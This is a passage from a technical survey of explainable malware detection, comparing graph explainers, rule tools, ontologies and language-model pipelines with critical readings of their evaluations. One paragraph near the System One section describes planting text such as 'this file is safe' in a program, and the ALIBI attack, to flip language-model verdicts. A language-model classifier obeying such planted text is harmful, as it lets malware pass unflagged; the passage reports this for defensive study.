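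CFGExplainer adds two small networks. The first gives each block j a score ψ_j between 0 and 1 based on its embedding z_j. The second predicts the class from the embeddings after multiplying each one by its score:

```
ψ_j  = scorer(z_j)
p    = classifier(ψ_1·z_1, ψ_2·z_2, …)
loss = −log p(class chosen by the original detector)
```

The two networks train together. Predicting the class correctly requires high scores for the blocks that matter, so nobody has to label blocks by hand. To explain a file, the program deletes the lowest-scoring 10% of the blocks, recomputes the embeddings and scores, and repeats until 10% of the graph is left.

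Herath and colleagues tested whether the detector still chose the right class when it received only the selected blocks. They used 1,056 graphs, on which the detector's accuracy was 98% when it received the whole graph:

| Method | Accuracy with 10% of the blocks | Accuracy with 20% of the blocks | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52% | 71% | 3.9 minutes |
| PGExplainer | 19% | 34% | 6.4 minutes |
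| SubgraphX | 16% | 20% | 127.8 minutes |
| GNNExplainer | 11% | 17% | 42.8 minutes |

Random guessing among 12 classes would be right about 8% of the time, so the older methods did little better than chance with a tenth of the graph. CFGExplainer is clearly the best of the four, although it needs about two hours of training beforehand. The comparison may omit its strongest competitor, because it includes no gradient-based method, and *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware* (2022) found these faster and better than perturbation-based methods on malware control-flow graphs. The selected part can also be large. In the biggest graph, 20% is about 1,470 of 7,352 blocks.

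The researchers read the selected blocks of 11 to 15 samples per family. Their best example of what order adds to a list of API calls is the Ldpinch family, which steals passwords. Its calls include `CreatePipe`, `CreateThread`, `ReadFile`, `send`, `recv` and `WriteFile`. One thread reads from a pipe, a channel between running programs, and sends the data over the network, while another receives data from the network and writes it to the pipe. That arrangement suggests a backdoor. The list alone would not, because a program that loads its settings from a file and saves a downloaded page might make much the same calls.

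This meaning can't have come from the detector, because its input records only how many calls a block contains. A block that calls `send` and one that calls `Sleep` could therefore have identical input features. CFGExplainer identified which blocks to read, and the researchers interpreted them.

Some of their other interpretations are doubtful. They consider it suspicious when malware overwrites the register `eax` right after a call, because `eax` holds the function's result. But one of their examples is a call to `Sleep`, which returns no result to overwrite. Another, from the Swizzor family, starts with a call to `SEH_prolog`, a helper routine that Microsoft's compiler inserts for error handling, so at least some of the selected code may be there because of build-tool artefacts.

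The selected blocks don't have to be connected, which makes the order harder to follow. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) propose building the subgraph edge by edge to make it more coherent. They also construct the graph while the program runs. This should capture code that was packed in the file, but it leaves out any branch not taken during the run, so it could miss everything MoonSms does at night.

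*MsDroid* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead divides an Android app's call graph into small subgraphs, or snippets, each belonging to a particular API call, and uses opcodes and permissions as features. Because the snippets are part of the detector's input, an explanation method doesn't have to extract them afterwards. For MoonSms, a snippet around `sendTextMessage()` could include both the function behind the Send button and the one that reacts to a change in signal strength. An analyst could then see that the app sends messages in two quite different situations.

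But the snippet wouldn't show the night-time condition, which a call graph leaves out. Malicious code without a recognisable API call also gets no snippet, because the search starts from those calls. And if the call graph lacks an arrow because Android itself starts the function, the trigger may be missing. Ipek and Sen (2025), in *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention*, also look for malicious code in API call graphs, so gaps in the graph would affect their system in the same way.

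### Classifying one class at a time

If researchers have examples of malicious classes, they can train a network to recognise them directly. In *DexBERT*, Sun, Allix and colleagues (2022) do this with a transformer that first learns Smali in general. They took 1,000 apps, removed duplicate classes, and trained the network on about 35 million instructions. It had to fill in hidden words and judge whether one instruction follows another. On new examples, it got 95.30% of the hidden words and 99.35% of the instruction pairs right. The first figure is somewhat inflated because slashes and commas made up over a fifth of the hidden words.

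A class is usually too long for the transformer, so DexBERT processes it in pieces:

1. The transformer turns each piece into 512 × 768 numbers.
2. An autoencoder compresses these to 128 numbers.
3. The program adds up the lists for all the pieces, giving one list of 128 numbers per class.
4. A small network with about 10,000 weights labels the class malicious or benign.

The third step is also pooling, but of the code's representation rather than importance scores. Addition worked better here than averaging or the other methods the researchers tried.

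The training labels came from a dataset called MYST, which was made by moving the malicious parts of 3,000 apps into real apps from Google Play. The 3,000 apps came from Mystique, another team's collection of automatically generated malware with a label for every class, so the malicious classes were known. DexBERT trained on 2,000 of the MYST apps and scored 74.93 percentage points higher on the other 1,000 than MKLDroid, an earlier system. MKLDroid must therefore have scored at most about 25%, which made it easy to beat. Code from one generator may also have a recognisable style, so DexBERT could do well by detecting inserted code instead of harmful code.

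Sun and colleagues therefore added a test on real apps. They obtained 88 apps that each had one class containing a known logic bomb, which is code that waits for a particular condition before it does harm. Nobody had labelled the other classes in those apps, so the test set combined 38 logic-bomb classes from them with 95 benign classes from 50 different, benign apps. DexBERT never had to pick the malicious class out from the other classes in the same app, which is what localisation means in practice. It could have separated the two groups by any difference between the apps they came from.

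### Asking a language model

MalLoc replaces the trained classifier with a general language model. Sun, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *MalLoc*, first convert an app to Smali and look up its malware family in a table of 12 behaviours, such as stealing private data or abusing text messages. The model then works in two phases:

1. For each class and each behaviour listed for the family, it receives the Smali code and a description of the behaviour, and decides whether the class implements it.
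2. If the answer is yes, it receives its own explanation along with the code, and lists the functions involved and the role of each.

To have a reliable answer key, the researchers wrote a demonstration app with 165 functions, 12 of them malicious. It steals contacts, generates fake advertising clicks and hides its icon:

| Model and method | Precision for functions | Recall for functions |
|---|---|---|
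| Phi-4, one prompt for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4, two phases | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1, one prompt for everything | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, two phases | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of listed functions that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious functions that the model listed. Splitting the task into two phases helped both models. With two phases, GPT-4.1 listed 22 functions, including all 12 malicious ones, so an analyst could skip about 87% of the app. Models from late 2026 are much more capable than either model and would probably do better.

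The team also tried GPT-4.1 on a real banking malware sample from the RuMMs family, which has 66 functions, most with meaningless names. GPT-4.1 listed 17 functions as malicious and identified four of the family's five known behaviours. The team checked all 17 by hand and judged every one correct. They couldn't calculate recall because nobody knows how many malicious functions the app contains.

MalLoc is given a table of behaviours to look for, but an analyst with malware from an unknown family wouldn't have such a list. Sun and colleagues also report no test on a benign app. A model that receives a list of malicious behaviours may find some in any messaging app, and these false alarms would take up the time that localisation is supposed to save analysts.

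### Who labelled the malicious code?

The evidence for all these systems rests on few labels:

| System | Source of the labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReflect and FINER | Researchers matched the malware's source code to the compiled files | 3 malware programs, with 197 malicious functions out of 3,211 |
| CFGExplainer | None for individual blocks | Researchers read 11 to 15 samples per family |
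| DexBERT | Researchers inserted automatically generated malicious classes into real apps; others labelled logic bombs by hand | 3,000 artificial apps and 88 real classes |
| MalLoc | The researchers wrote one app and checked the model's answers on another | 12 malicious functions, plus 17 answers judged correct |

The first row is the best of these because source code shows what each function was for. But Downing and colleagues couldn't find 14% to 30% of the malicious functions in the compiled files, and counted them as benign. They point out that DeepReflect's true rate of false alarms is therefore lower than it appears. This is right if the tool highlighted those functions, but any it didn't highlight are misses left out of the count.

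They also corrected some labels after examining DeepReflect's apparent false alarms. One function deleted the history of remote-desktop connections, which is malicious. Correcting wrong labels is reasonable, but checking mainly the functions a tool has highlighted can only improve that tool's results. FINER's comparison with DeepReflect uses the same three programs, and three of the 13 files contain only one malicious function each.

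Better labels wouldn't show whether the detector used the functions that an explanation identifies. This question doesn't apply to DeepReflect, DexBERT and MalLoc, because they don't explain a detector's classification. CFGExplainer does, but its test shows only that the selected blocks are often sufficient to reproduce the classification, not that they are malicious.

FINER is the only one of these systems with evidence on both whether it finds malicious code and whether the functions it lists drive the detector's verdict. On the labelled Windows files, it ranked malicious functions above benign ones 90% of the time. On the ordinary test files, replacing the top 25 functions lowered the same detector's score by only 0.21. FINER can therefore be a good guide to malicious code even though the functions it lists account for a small part of the verdict. Its scores also describe the retrained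 detector, so an analyst can't use them to explain why the original one flagged a file.

A more direct test would be to replace only the labelled malicious functions in a file and run the detector again. If the score stayed at 97%, the detector would have flagged the file for some other reason, even if the explanation had located the malicious code accurately. He and colleagues had the labels and software to do this, but they don't report such a test.

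## Describing behaviour with rules, ontologies and language models

Suppose the search through the flashlight app has ended at one function, which reads each incoming text message and sends it to a fixed phone number. An analyst would describe this as "forwards text messages". A tool that writes reports has to produce that phrase from the instructions by itself. Some tools do this with hand-written rules, others with a fixed vocabulary of behaviours, and many newer ones with a language model.

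A description of what an app does doesn't explain why a detector scored the app at 97%. Most of the systems below never examine a neural detector, and several replace it by giving their own verdict along with the description.

### Rules about combinations of calls

capa is an open-source tool that matches hand-written rules against the code of executables. Each rule has a name and a list of things that must occur together. Basciano and colleagues ran it on code recovered by Ghidra, a free decompiler, and used its results in their text summaries of Windows programs. Many capa rules also carry a label from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

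Here is a simplified rule for process injection, in which malware makes another running program execute its code:

```
name:   inject code into another process
where:  within one function
all of:
    OpenProcess           # get access to the other program
    VirtualAllocEx        # reserve memory inside it
    WriteProcessMemory    # copy code into that memory
    CreateRemoteThread    # start the code
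```

If a function makes all four calls, the tool reports the rule's name and the function's address, and an analyst can check the match in about a minute. If the malware makes two of the calls in one function and two in another, the rule doesn't match. A rule that covered the whole file would still match, but it would also match a program that makes the four calls for unrelated reasons.

Quark-Engine, an open-source tool for Android, checks a similar kind of rule in five steps. A rule names the permissions a behaviour needs and two API calls. For message forwarding, the calls could be `getMessageBody()`, which reads a text message, and `sendTextMessage()`. In simplified form, the suspicious function contains these lines:

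```
v3 = getMessageBody(v2)
sendTextMessage(v4, v3)
```

Compare it with a harmless app that displays each incoming message and then replies "I'm driving":

| Check | Forwarding app | Auto-reply app |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The app requests the permissions | Yes | Yes |
| 2. At least one of the calls occurs | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Both calls occur | Yes | Yes |
| 4. They occur in the right order | Yes | Yes |
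| 5. Both calls handle the same register | Yes, `v3` | No |

The tool assigns higher confidence to a behaviour the more checks an app passes. The fifth check, which looks for a shared register, is the most valuable because, unlike importance scores, it gives some evidence that the app sends the very messages it reads. This evidence isn't conclusive, because compilers reuse registers for unrelated values. The check can also miss real forwarding if the app writes the message to a file and another function sends it later.

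A match guarantees that the rule's conditions hold in the recovered code. The same file always gives the same result, and anyone can check it by reading the rule and the code. But the code may never run, and the behaviour may be legitimate. For example, an app that forwards messages to its owner's second phone passes all five checks.

Rules also miss any behaviour that nobody has written a rule for, and any call whose name the malware hides. In the DeepReflect experiments, capa missed the keystroke recorder because the malware hid the names of its calls. Packed code causes the same problem on a larger scale. capa and Quark-Engine describe the program, so neither explains a neural detector's verdict.

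### Learning rules in a fixed vocabulary

Someone has to write each of those rules by hand, whereas an ontology makes it possible to learn rules from examples. An ontology is a fixed set of categories with defined relations between them, so every learned rule consists of terms an analyst can look up.

In *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis*, Homola, Anthony and colleagues describe an ontology for Windows programs. Its 195 classes cover the file, its sections and the actions it can perform. It groups 139 kinds of action, such as writing to a file or opening a network connection, into 17 broader categories. They used it to describe 400,000 malicious and 400,000 benign files from EMBER, a public dataset of features extracted from Windows programs.

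One way to learn rules, called concept learning, searches for an expression φ that fits the malware and no benign file. If K is everything known about the files, the ideal φ satisfies

```
K and "malware means φ"  imply       that e is malware,  for every malicious file e
K and "malware means φ"  don't imply that e is malware,  for every benign file e
```

No φ achieves this on real data, so the program looks for one that comes close. These are some of the results, translated from logical notation:

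| Method | Learned rule for malware |
|---|---|
| Concept learning | At least three writable sections with non-standard names |
| Fuzzy concept learning, which also uses quantities | A program file that creates a window, imports very few functions and contains few web addresses |
| Knowledge-graph embedding, which represents the facts as vectors | No debug information and the program handles processes, or a program file with several executable sections |
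| Anchor, applied to a neural network | A high-entropy section, a section both writable and executable, and writing to a file |

All four are easy to read, but they describe little distinctive behaviour. Nearly all desktop programs create windows and write to files, and the other conditions mostly concern how the file was built or packed. The neural network shows the same pattern. Its three most important features according to SHAP were debug information, being a library, and having a high-entropy section. Giving a learning method a vocabulary of 139 actions evidently doesn't ensure that it uses them. Malware experts told the team that many of the rules were simpler and less insightful than they had hoped.

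The action names are also weaker evidence than a capa match, which points to the matching code. They are standardised names for the functions that a file imports, so "writes to a file" means only that the program could call a function that writes to files.

| Method | Files available | F1 or accuracy | False alarms | Relation to a neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 800,000 | 91% | 7% | Is the detector |
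| Rules extracted from it with an extended Anchor | 800,000 | 80% | 12% | Explain it |
| Decision tree | 800,000 | 92% | 9% | Replaces it |
| Logic Explained Network | 800,000 | 92% | 7% | Replaces it |
| Concept learning (PARCEL) | 1,000 | 77% | 15% | Replaces it |

The extracted rules did noticeably worse than the network they came from, so they must give different verdicts from it on many files. A Logic Explained Network avoids much of this gap because it is a neural network designed to produce logical rules for its own decisions, although simplifying those rules can still make them somewhat less faithful to the network. Concept learning gives the most expressive rules but is so slow that the general tests used only 1,000 files at a time. Concept learning did much better on single malware families. When the researchers combined rules for five families, one algorithm reached an F1 score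 of 91% with a false alarm rate of 0.24%.

Even a formal rule can be mistranslated into English. Homola and colleagues describe one rule as requiring the absence of high entropy in a section called UPX1, but the formula requires its presence. They report that experts accepted another rule as a sign of "packed or unsigned malware", but the printed formula requires a signature, probably because a negation sign was lost. A program that translated the formulas mechanically could avoid such errors.

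### From decompiled code to a report

Language models don't need a rule for every behaviour. A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. A decompiler turns the app's DEX bytecode into Java-like source or another readable form.
2. A program selects the code that seems worth reading.
3. The language model summarises each selected function.
4. It combines these summaries into a description of what the functions do together.
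5. It writes a report, usually with a verdict.

For the flashlight app, step 3 might produce "reads the text of an incoming message" for one function and "sends a text to a number" for another. Step 4 can combine these into "forwards text messages" only if the pipeline has kept the connection between the two functions. Step 5 must then assess whether a flashlight app has a legitimate reason to forward text messages.

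Selection matters because apps are large and most of their code is harmless. In *LAMD*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with an unusually long input limit for its time, all 1,547,806 lines of an app's decompiled code, and the service rejected the request as too large. A second app, from a family that commits text-message fraud, fit within the limit, but the model classified it as benign because it mistook the code for part of xUtils, a common programming library. When the researchers gave the model only selected code, it recognised the malware.

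Newer models accept longer inputs and read code better, so both failures may now be rarer. But a long input still costs more, and a malicious function can still be a tiny fraction of it.

### Slices that lead to sensitive calls

LAMD starts from a list of API calls that access or transmit sensitive data. For each such call in the app, it keeps only the instructions that can affect the call, a technique called backward slicing. Take this function:

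```
1  hour   = currentHour()
2  colour = readSetting("colour")
3  drawButton(colour)
4  id     = getDeviceId()
5  if hour < 5:
6      sendTextMessage(server_number, id)
```

The slice starts at line 6 with the two values passed to the call. LAMD keeps line 4 because it supplies `id`, line 5 because it controls whether the call happens, and line 1 because line 5 depends on it. It drops lines 2 and 3 because they have no effect on the message. The value of `server_number` comes from outside this function, so the search continues in that function's callers.

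The slice preserves the night-time condition, which an API checklist or a call graph would lose. It also leaves out most of the harmless code that had misled Gemini. But a behaviour that uses no call on the list can't appear in the report. The search for callers also presumably depends on a call graph, which may have gaps.

The language model then summarises each sliced function, uses those summaries to describe what the app does with each sensitive call, and finally assesses the whole app. The second step is needed because apps can use the same call for different purposes. For example, `getDeviceId()` is harmless if the app only writes the identifier to a local log, but not if a function called `sendImeiToServer()` uses it.

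To catch invented details, LAMD has the model list how the variables in a slice relate to the sensitive call and to each other:

```
coverage = correct relations / all selected relations
```

If coverage is below 0.95, LAMD revises the function's summary. This check tests whether the model followed the data, but a model could list every relation correctly and still misjudge what the code is for. In LAMD's report on the fraud app, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the app collects the phone's location "without user consent". The selected code cannot support this claim, because a slice that ends at the location call may not include the screen on which an app asks for consent.

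Qian and colleagues collected 13,794 apps from 2014 to 2023 and used 9,046 of them as three test sets, each further in time from the training data than the last. LAMD's F1 score was about 90% on all three, while Drebin's fell from 81% to 62%. Removing the consistency check lowered LAMD's score to about 87%, and removing the three levels lowered it to about 76%, so most of the benefit came from the levels.

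The comparison favours LAMD in two ways. Drebin and the other conventional detectors had only about 4,700 apps left to train on, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, so it could have included reports about almost any malware in the test sets. The researchers therefore also tested LAMD on apps from November and December 2023, where its F1 score was 85.7%. Drebin scored 83.7% in the matching test, but on different apps, from May and June 2020, so the two-point gap shows very little.

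These numbers all measure detection. To evaluate the descriptions, the team took 100 correctly detected malware samples and checked whether LAMD's description of each fitted the right one of six categories, such as adware or backdoor. It did for 81 of them. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the descriptions, and a description could fit "trojan" while getting most of its details wrong.

### Retrieving functions by their summaries

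*TraceRAG* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reverses two of the steps, summarising every function first and selecting afterwards. A language model removes code that can't affect the result, then writes a short description of each function. TraceRAG converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and stores them with the code.

It then searches this collection with 11 questions, such as whether the app sends messages that may cost the user money. For each question it retrieves the five functions whose descriptions match best, and a language model discards any that are irrelevant. Another model call analyses the rest. If a function calls another that is unfamiliar, the model can request the called function by class and name, which lets it follow a chain of calls through the app.

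One app in the study contains a function that hides text by picking characters from a longer string. The function starts six characters from the end and moves backwards by four and two places in turn. From the string `qskmtwzsbhvea`, for example, it would pick the `s` at position 7, the `m` at position 3 and the `s` at position 1 (counting from zero), which gives `sms`. A rule that searches for the text "sms" would find nothing, but the model's description correctly identified the function as one that rearranges a string to hide it.

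That app has 86,035 functions after splitting, and TraceRAG retrieves at most 55 of them for the 11 questions before any follow-up requests, so the result depends heavily on the summaries. When the researchers searched the raw code without summaries, the top five results contained no valid match. When they summarised whole files without splitting and cleaning them, TraceRAG found only two of the seven kinds of behaviour that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, had reported. Both tests used only this app. The researchers acknowledge that the cleaning step can also delete code that matters.

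In its evaluation, TraceRAG flagged all 70 apps labelled malicious but also 10 of the 30 labelled benign, for an accuracy of 90%. The researchers then checked the 30 apps labelled benign against newer scans and the code. They concluded that seven of the ten alarms were right and that TraceRAG had missed one malicious app among the other 20, which raised accuracy to 96%. They describe no similar check of the 70 apps labelled malicious. The three remaining false alarms were apps that made ordinary network connections. The model couldn't identify what was at the other end and treated the connections as malicious.

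For behaviour, TraceRAG had to decide whether each malicious app belonged to each of three broad categories. It got 176 of these 210 decisions right, or 83.8%. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out how many apps were in each category, and so how well a much simpler method would do:

| Category | Apps with the behaviour, of 70 | Correct, TraceRAG | Correct, same answer for every app |
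|---|---|---|---|
| Information theft | 69 | 62 | 69 |
| Financial abuse | 29 | 53 | 41 |
| Privilege abuse | 45 | 61 | 45 |
| Total | 143 | 176 (83.8%) | 155 (73.8%) |

TraceRAG did worse on information theft than a program that always answers "yes", but on the other two categories it clearly learned something from the code. The labels are also uncertain. They came from VirusTotal's behaviour reports, but the four VirusTotal sandboxes listed in the study covered at most 58 of the 70 malicious apps between them, so some labels must have come from elsewhere.

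Specialists from Google's Android security team also reviewed TraceRAG's reports on 24 apps labelled as malware. They rated the detailed analysis 3.69 out of 5 for usefulness. The section with the app's basic details scored 4.83, but copying details such as the package name doesn't require a language model. In 19 of 29 responses (66%), the reported behaviours matched the specialist's own analysis. The specialists judged the verdict accurate in only 16 of 30 responses (53%) and inaccurate in five, and were unsure in the other nine. These results are less favourable than the 96%, and probably more relevant to whether an analyst could rely on the reports.

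### What the selection methods have in common

| | LAMD | TraceRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A list of sensitive API calls | 11 questions about behaviour |
| Code the model analyses | Instructions that affect each call | Up to five functions per question, then functions they call |
| Language model | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
| Test apps | 9,046 | 100 |
| Detection | F1 of about 90% | Accuracy of 90%, or 96% after relabelling |
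| Description | Right category for 81 of 100 samples | 176 of 210 category decisions right |
| Cost per app | About $0.20 | About $6 |

Slicing takes less computation because it leaves most of the app out of the language model's input. Retrieval is easier to extend because anyone can add a question in plain language, but it can fail without warning if a summary misstates or omits what a function does. Both systems replace the neural detector, so neither report explains why DexRay or DAMD flagged the same app.

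ForeDroid, another system from 2025, is scenario-aware, meaning it considers the situation in which an app uses a sensitive call. This context could help distinguish a backup app from spyware that contains the same code. ForeDroid combines detection with explanation, so it too replaces the detector. MalLoc has a model examine every class for behaviours already known from the malware's family, instead of selecting code by sensitive calls or by meaning.

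Some systems restrict what a generated description can include. *Beyond decision* (2025) introduces ProMal, which finds "malicious behaviour trajectories" in malware and uses a knowledge graph to turn them into descriptions. People had to label the trajectories by hand to build the graph. The approach resembles XMal's fixed rules, but its units are larger than single API calls. ProMal describes malware but doesn't explain a detector's verdict.

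*MalQwen* (2025) trains a language model on 429 malware samples with expert-labelled reports. It scores 0.84 for text-message malware on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. This is a poor test of accuracy here because similar sentences can describe different behaviours. For example, XMal confused "sends messages to premium-rate numbers" with "sends messages to the user's contacts".

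### Decompiled code or disassembly

All these pipelines depend on the first step. An early experiment by Fujii and Yamagishi (2024), in *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM*, tested how much the form of the code matters. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and one Windows ransomware sample, Babuk. A published expert article described 11 things the malware does. GPT-4 received the program's 62 own functions one at a time, either decompiled or as disassembly, with five different prompts:

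| Prompt | Behaviours covered, decompiled code | Behaviours covered, disassembly |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the function | 9 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Explain it as a malware analyst | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Summarise the function | 9 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Explain it as an analyst, focusing on suspicious parts | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Explain it as in a malware analysis article | 10 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The form of the input mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. Babuk's source code had already leaked, so GPT-4 may have recognised some of it, but this alone can't explain the gap between the two inputs, because both came from the same file. The result is now mainly of historical interest because current models are much better at reading low-level code. One sample is also too few to estimate how large the gap is in general.

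Six analysts then used the explanations that focused on suspicious parts. They rated the practicality of the explanations at 3.17 out of 4 on average, although nobody worked without them for comparison. One of the most experienced analysts complained that the model had forced a connection between unrelated code and malware. This is a predictable result of telling a model to look for suspicious parts, and it could easily happen with TraceRAG too, because its summaries also have to identify possible malicious intent. Most of the analysts also worried that sending code to an outside service could reveal a victim's name or passwords stored in the malware.

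Language models can also do the decompiling. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4CodeRE*, trained models on Windows malware to translate assembly into source code and back. They compared the output with reference source code, and also checked whether it would compile and run:

| Model | Similarity in meaning to the reference | Output that compiles and runs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4CodeRE, one model for both directions | 0.81 | 86% |
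| LLM4CodeRE, separate add-on modules | 0.85 | 53% |
| LLM4Decompile, an earlier system | Lower | 48% |
| DeepSeek, a general model | Lower | 15% |

The version whose output looked most like the reference produced code that ran much less often, so similarity is a poor guide to whether the code works. Code that runs can still omit important behaviour. A translation that left out the line that deletes the user's files would still compile and run, but the analyst would never learn about the deletion. Ordinary decompilers also make mistakes, but they don't fill gaps with plausible code as a language model can.

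The tests of LLM4CodeRE excluded every sample longer than 1,024 tokens, which rules out most whole programs. They also covered only Windows malware, and Jelodar and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to mobile apps. Android has less need for such a tool, because DEX bytecode keeps class structure, types and API names that machine code loses. LLM4CodeRE produces text for an analyst or another model to read, but gives no verdict.

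### Agents that examine whole files

Unlike a pipeline, which performs its steps in a fixed order, an agent chooses its next step based on what it has found. Microsoft announced an agent called Project Ire in August 2025. Given a Windows file of unknown origin, it identifies the file's type and structure and reconstructs its control flow with Ghidra and angr. A language model then calls further tools to examine individual functions. The system records its findings as a chain of evidence, checks its claims against statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers, and gives a verdict with a report.

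Microsoft published results for two tests:

| Files | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems couldn't classify | 0.89 | 0.26 |

The second test is closer to the work an analyst would want an agent to do. When Project Ire called one of these difficult files malicious, it was usually right, but it missed about three-quarters of the malware. Both tests measure the accuracy of its verdicts, but not how many statements in its reports were correct. Project Ire produces its own verdict, so it replaces a detector rather than explaining a detector's verdict.

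Google began with a narrower task. From April 2023, VirusTotal's Code Insight used a language model to explain PowerShell scripts, which are already readable text. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the decompiled code of the WannaCry worm in a single request. Google reported that the model took 34 seconds and found the web address that WannaCry contacts before it spreads. But WannaCry is among the most thoroughly documented malware, so the model could have reproduced the address from published descriptions without interpreting the code.

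On ordinary samples, language models used this way have done less well than conventional detectors. Basciano and colleagues cite a study by Chawla and Prasad in which Gemini 2.5 Pro classified decompiled Windows programs with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a detector made of decision trees. On samples from 2025, Gemini's accuracy was 64.2%. Stronger models have come out since, and they would probably score higher. But a language model doesn't have to be the best detector to describe files well, so an app store could use a fast detector to choose the suspicious files and have a language model describe only those.

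### Asking about one behaviour at a time

A different use of language models appeared in autumn 2026. So-called System One decision models read a description and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer, but write no text. Basciano and colleagues used their tools to produce text summaries of Windows programs, then gave the summaries to 11 of these models and two ordinary language models.

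The 13 models had AUCs from 0.40 to 0.86 when asked only whether the program was malware. Each model was then asked about 28 malicious behaviours and 4 signs of a benign program, one at a time. A set of decision trees trained on the 32 answers reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98, with an improvement for every model.

Training the trees was essential. A simpler approach combines the probabilities p of the malicious behaviours with a fixed formula for the chance that at least one is present:

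```
1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_28)
```

If a model gives each of 28 behaviours a probability of only 5%, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%, so low probabilities for many behaviours can add up to an alarm. The actual formula also reduced the score for signs of a benign program, but for every model it still did worse than a trained combination.

The language model's answers depend partly on rules. The question about process injection, for instance, refers the language model to the program's imports and capabilities, and the capabilities in the summary are capa's rule matches. If the summary already lists "inject code into another process", the language model only has to read it. A simple statistical model that used the facts in the summary directly, without a language model, reached an AUC of 0.990, higher than was reached with any language model's 32 answers.

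The team's final system, S1Mal, gives its trees the 32 answers plus a score computed from the internal numbers of one of the models, CLM-8B. It found 93.5% of the malware with 1.45% false alarms, and it shows the analyst the answers along with each verdict. S1Mal replaces a conventional detector, and its answers only partly explain its verdicts. The AUC was 0.976 with the answers alone, 0.995 with the answers and the score, and about 0.995 with the score alone. The trees may therefore rely mostly on the score, which doesn't correspond to any named behaviour. An analyst could see "process injection: yes" beside an alarm that this answer hardly influenced.

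CLM-8B never confirmed a capability that was missing from the summary, but it reported 17% of randomly chosen import names as present when they weren't. Rewording the 32 questions changed 23% of the verdicts based on the answers, so the wording has to stay fixed.

Text planted by an attacker was a more serious problem. Inserting claims such as "this file is safe" among a program's strings moved only 11% of the individual answers towards "benign", but many small shifts together cut the detection rate based on those answers from 59.5% to 1.5%. Verdicts generated by a language model have the same weakness. The ALIBI attack, cited by Basciano and colleagues, reversed 30 of 35 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro by placing a false story about the file's legitimate purpose in a part of the file that never runs. MARS, another system they discuss, can use fixed rules to score a language model's claims about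 behaviour instead of letting the model give the verdict.

### Connecting the description to a detector's verdict

LAMD could correctly report that the flashlight app forwards text messages even if a neural detector had flagged the app only because of its advertising library. In that case, the report would not explain the detector's verdict.

FINER could rank the functions that most affected the detector's score, and a language model could describe only those, which would tie the description to the detector's decision. If the top functions load advertisements, a developer reading the description would learn of the detector's mistake. The explanation would still be incomplete, because FINER's top functions account for only a small part of the score. LAMD selects code by sensitive calls and TraceRAG by questions, which makes sense for finding malware but does not account for which code another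 detector used.

Homola and colleagues suggest that future work could connect ontologies to neural networks more directly by recognising ontology terms in a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers would label files with terms such as "writes to a file" and train a small classifier to predict each term from the detector's activations. If this succeeded, the analyst would get a list of behaviours that the activations distinguish. This comes closer than a written report to translating what the network has learned. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so researchers would still have to change the activations linked to a term and check whether the malware score changes.

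## Checking behaviour claims against code and expert reports

A well-written report can still make claims that the code doesn't support, as LAMD's report on a fraud app did about user consent. An analyst would have to check each statement against the code before relying on the report. Several research teams have tried to do this systematically.

### When is a claim supported?

Suppose a language model writes this about the flashlight app: "`SmsReceiver.onReceive` reads each incoming text message. `Uploader.send` sends data to a server. The app therefore steals its user's messages." An analyst can rely on the conclusion only if three conditions hold:

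1. The cited functions exist in the app.
2. Each function does what the report claims.
3. The claims together establish the conclusion.

The report would read just as well if any of these claims were false. The model might have invented `Uploader.send`, since many apps have a function with a name like that. This is called hallucinated evidence, and a program can catch it by searching the app's list of functions. If the function exists, it might only save data on the phone, and somebody would have to read its code to find out. If it does send data, that data might still be something other than the messages.

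To establish theft, the analyst needs a path from the messages to the server. That path can be hard to find even when it exists. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real app that extracts the sender and text of each message, puts them in a request and adds the request to a queue. Android later runs the code that sends the request over the internet. No direct chain of calls in the app connects the queueing to the sending, so a tool that follows only calls could stop at the queue.

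A report can meet all three conditions and still leave out the worst thing the app does. To find such omissions, researchers need a reference that lists what the app does.

CAMA, an early benchmark, shows how hard it is to manage without one. He, She and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Code LLMs for Android Malware Analysis*, had four open code models summarise functions from 118 malicious apps and suggest names for them. Two of the models also rated each function's maliciousness from 0 to 10. For the other two, a larger model gave the ratings, based on the summaries and names they had produced. Nobody had labelled the functions, so the team used indirect tests:

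- Consistency: a model that gave its own ratings rates each function again from its own summary. If it misreads the function the same way both times, it passes.
- Fidelity: a program removes the descriptions of the top-rated functions and measures how far a separate classifier's confidence falls. For the CodeT5 model, removing two functions lowered it by 33%, five by 13% and eight by 40%, which looks like a lot of noise.
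- Semantic relevance: a program compares the wording of the model's description of the app with a reference. GPT-4 had written the references, so a model could score well by repeating GPT-4's mistakes.

### How MalEval works

Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark, MalEval, around 62 reports by experts at security companies, which cover 230 malicious Android apps from 56 families. The benchmark also includes 25 benign apps that stand in for a detector's false alarms.

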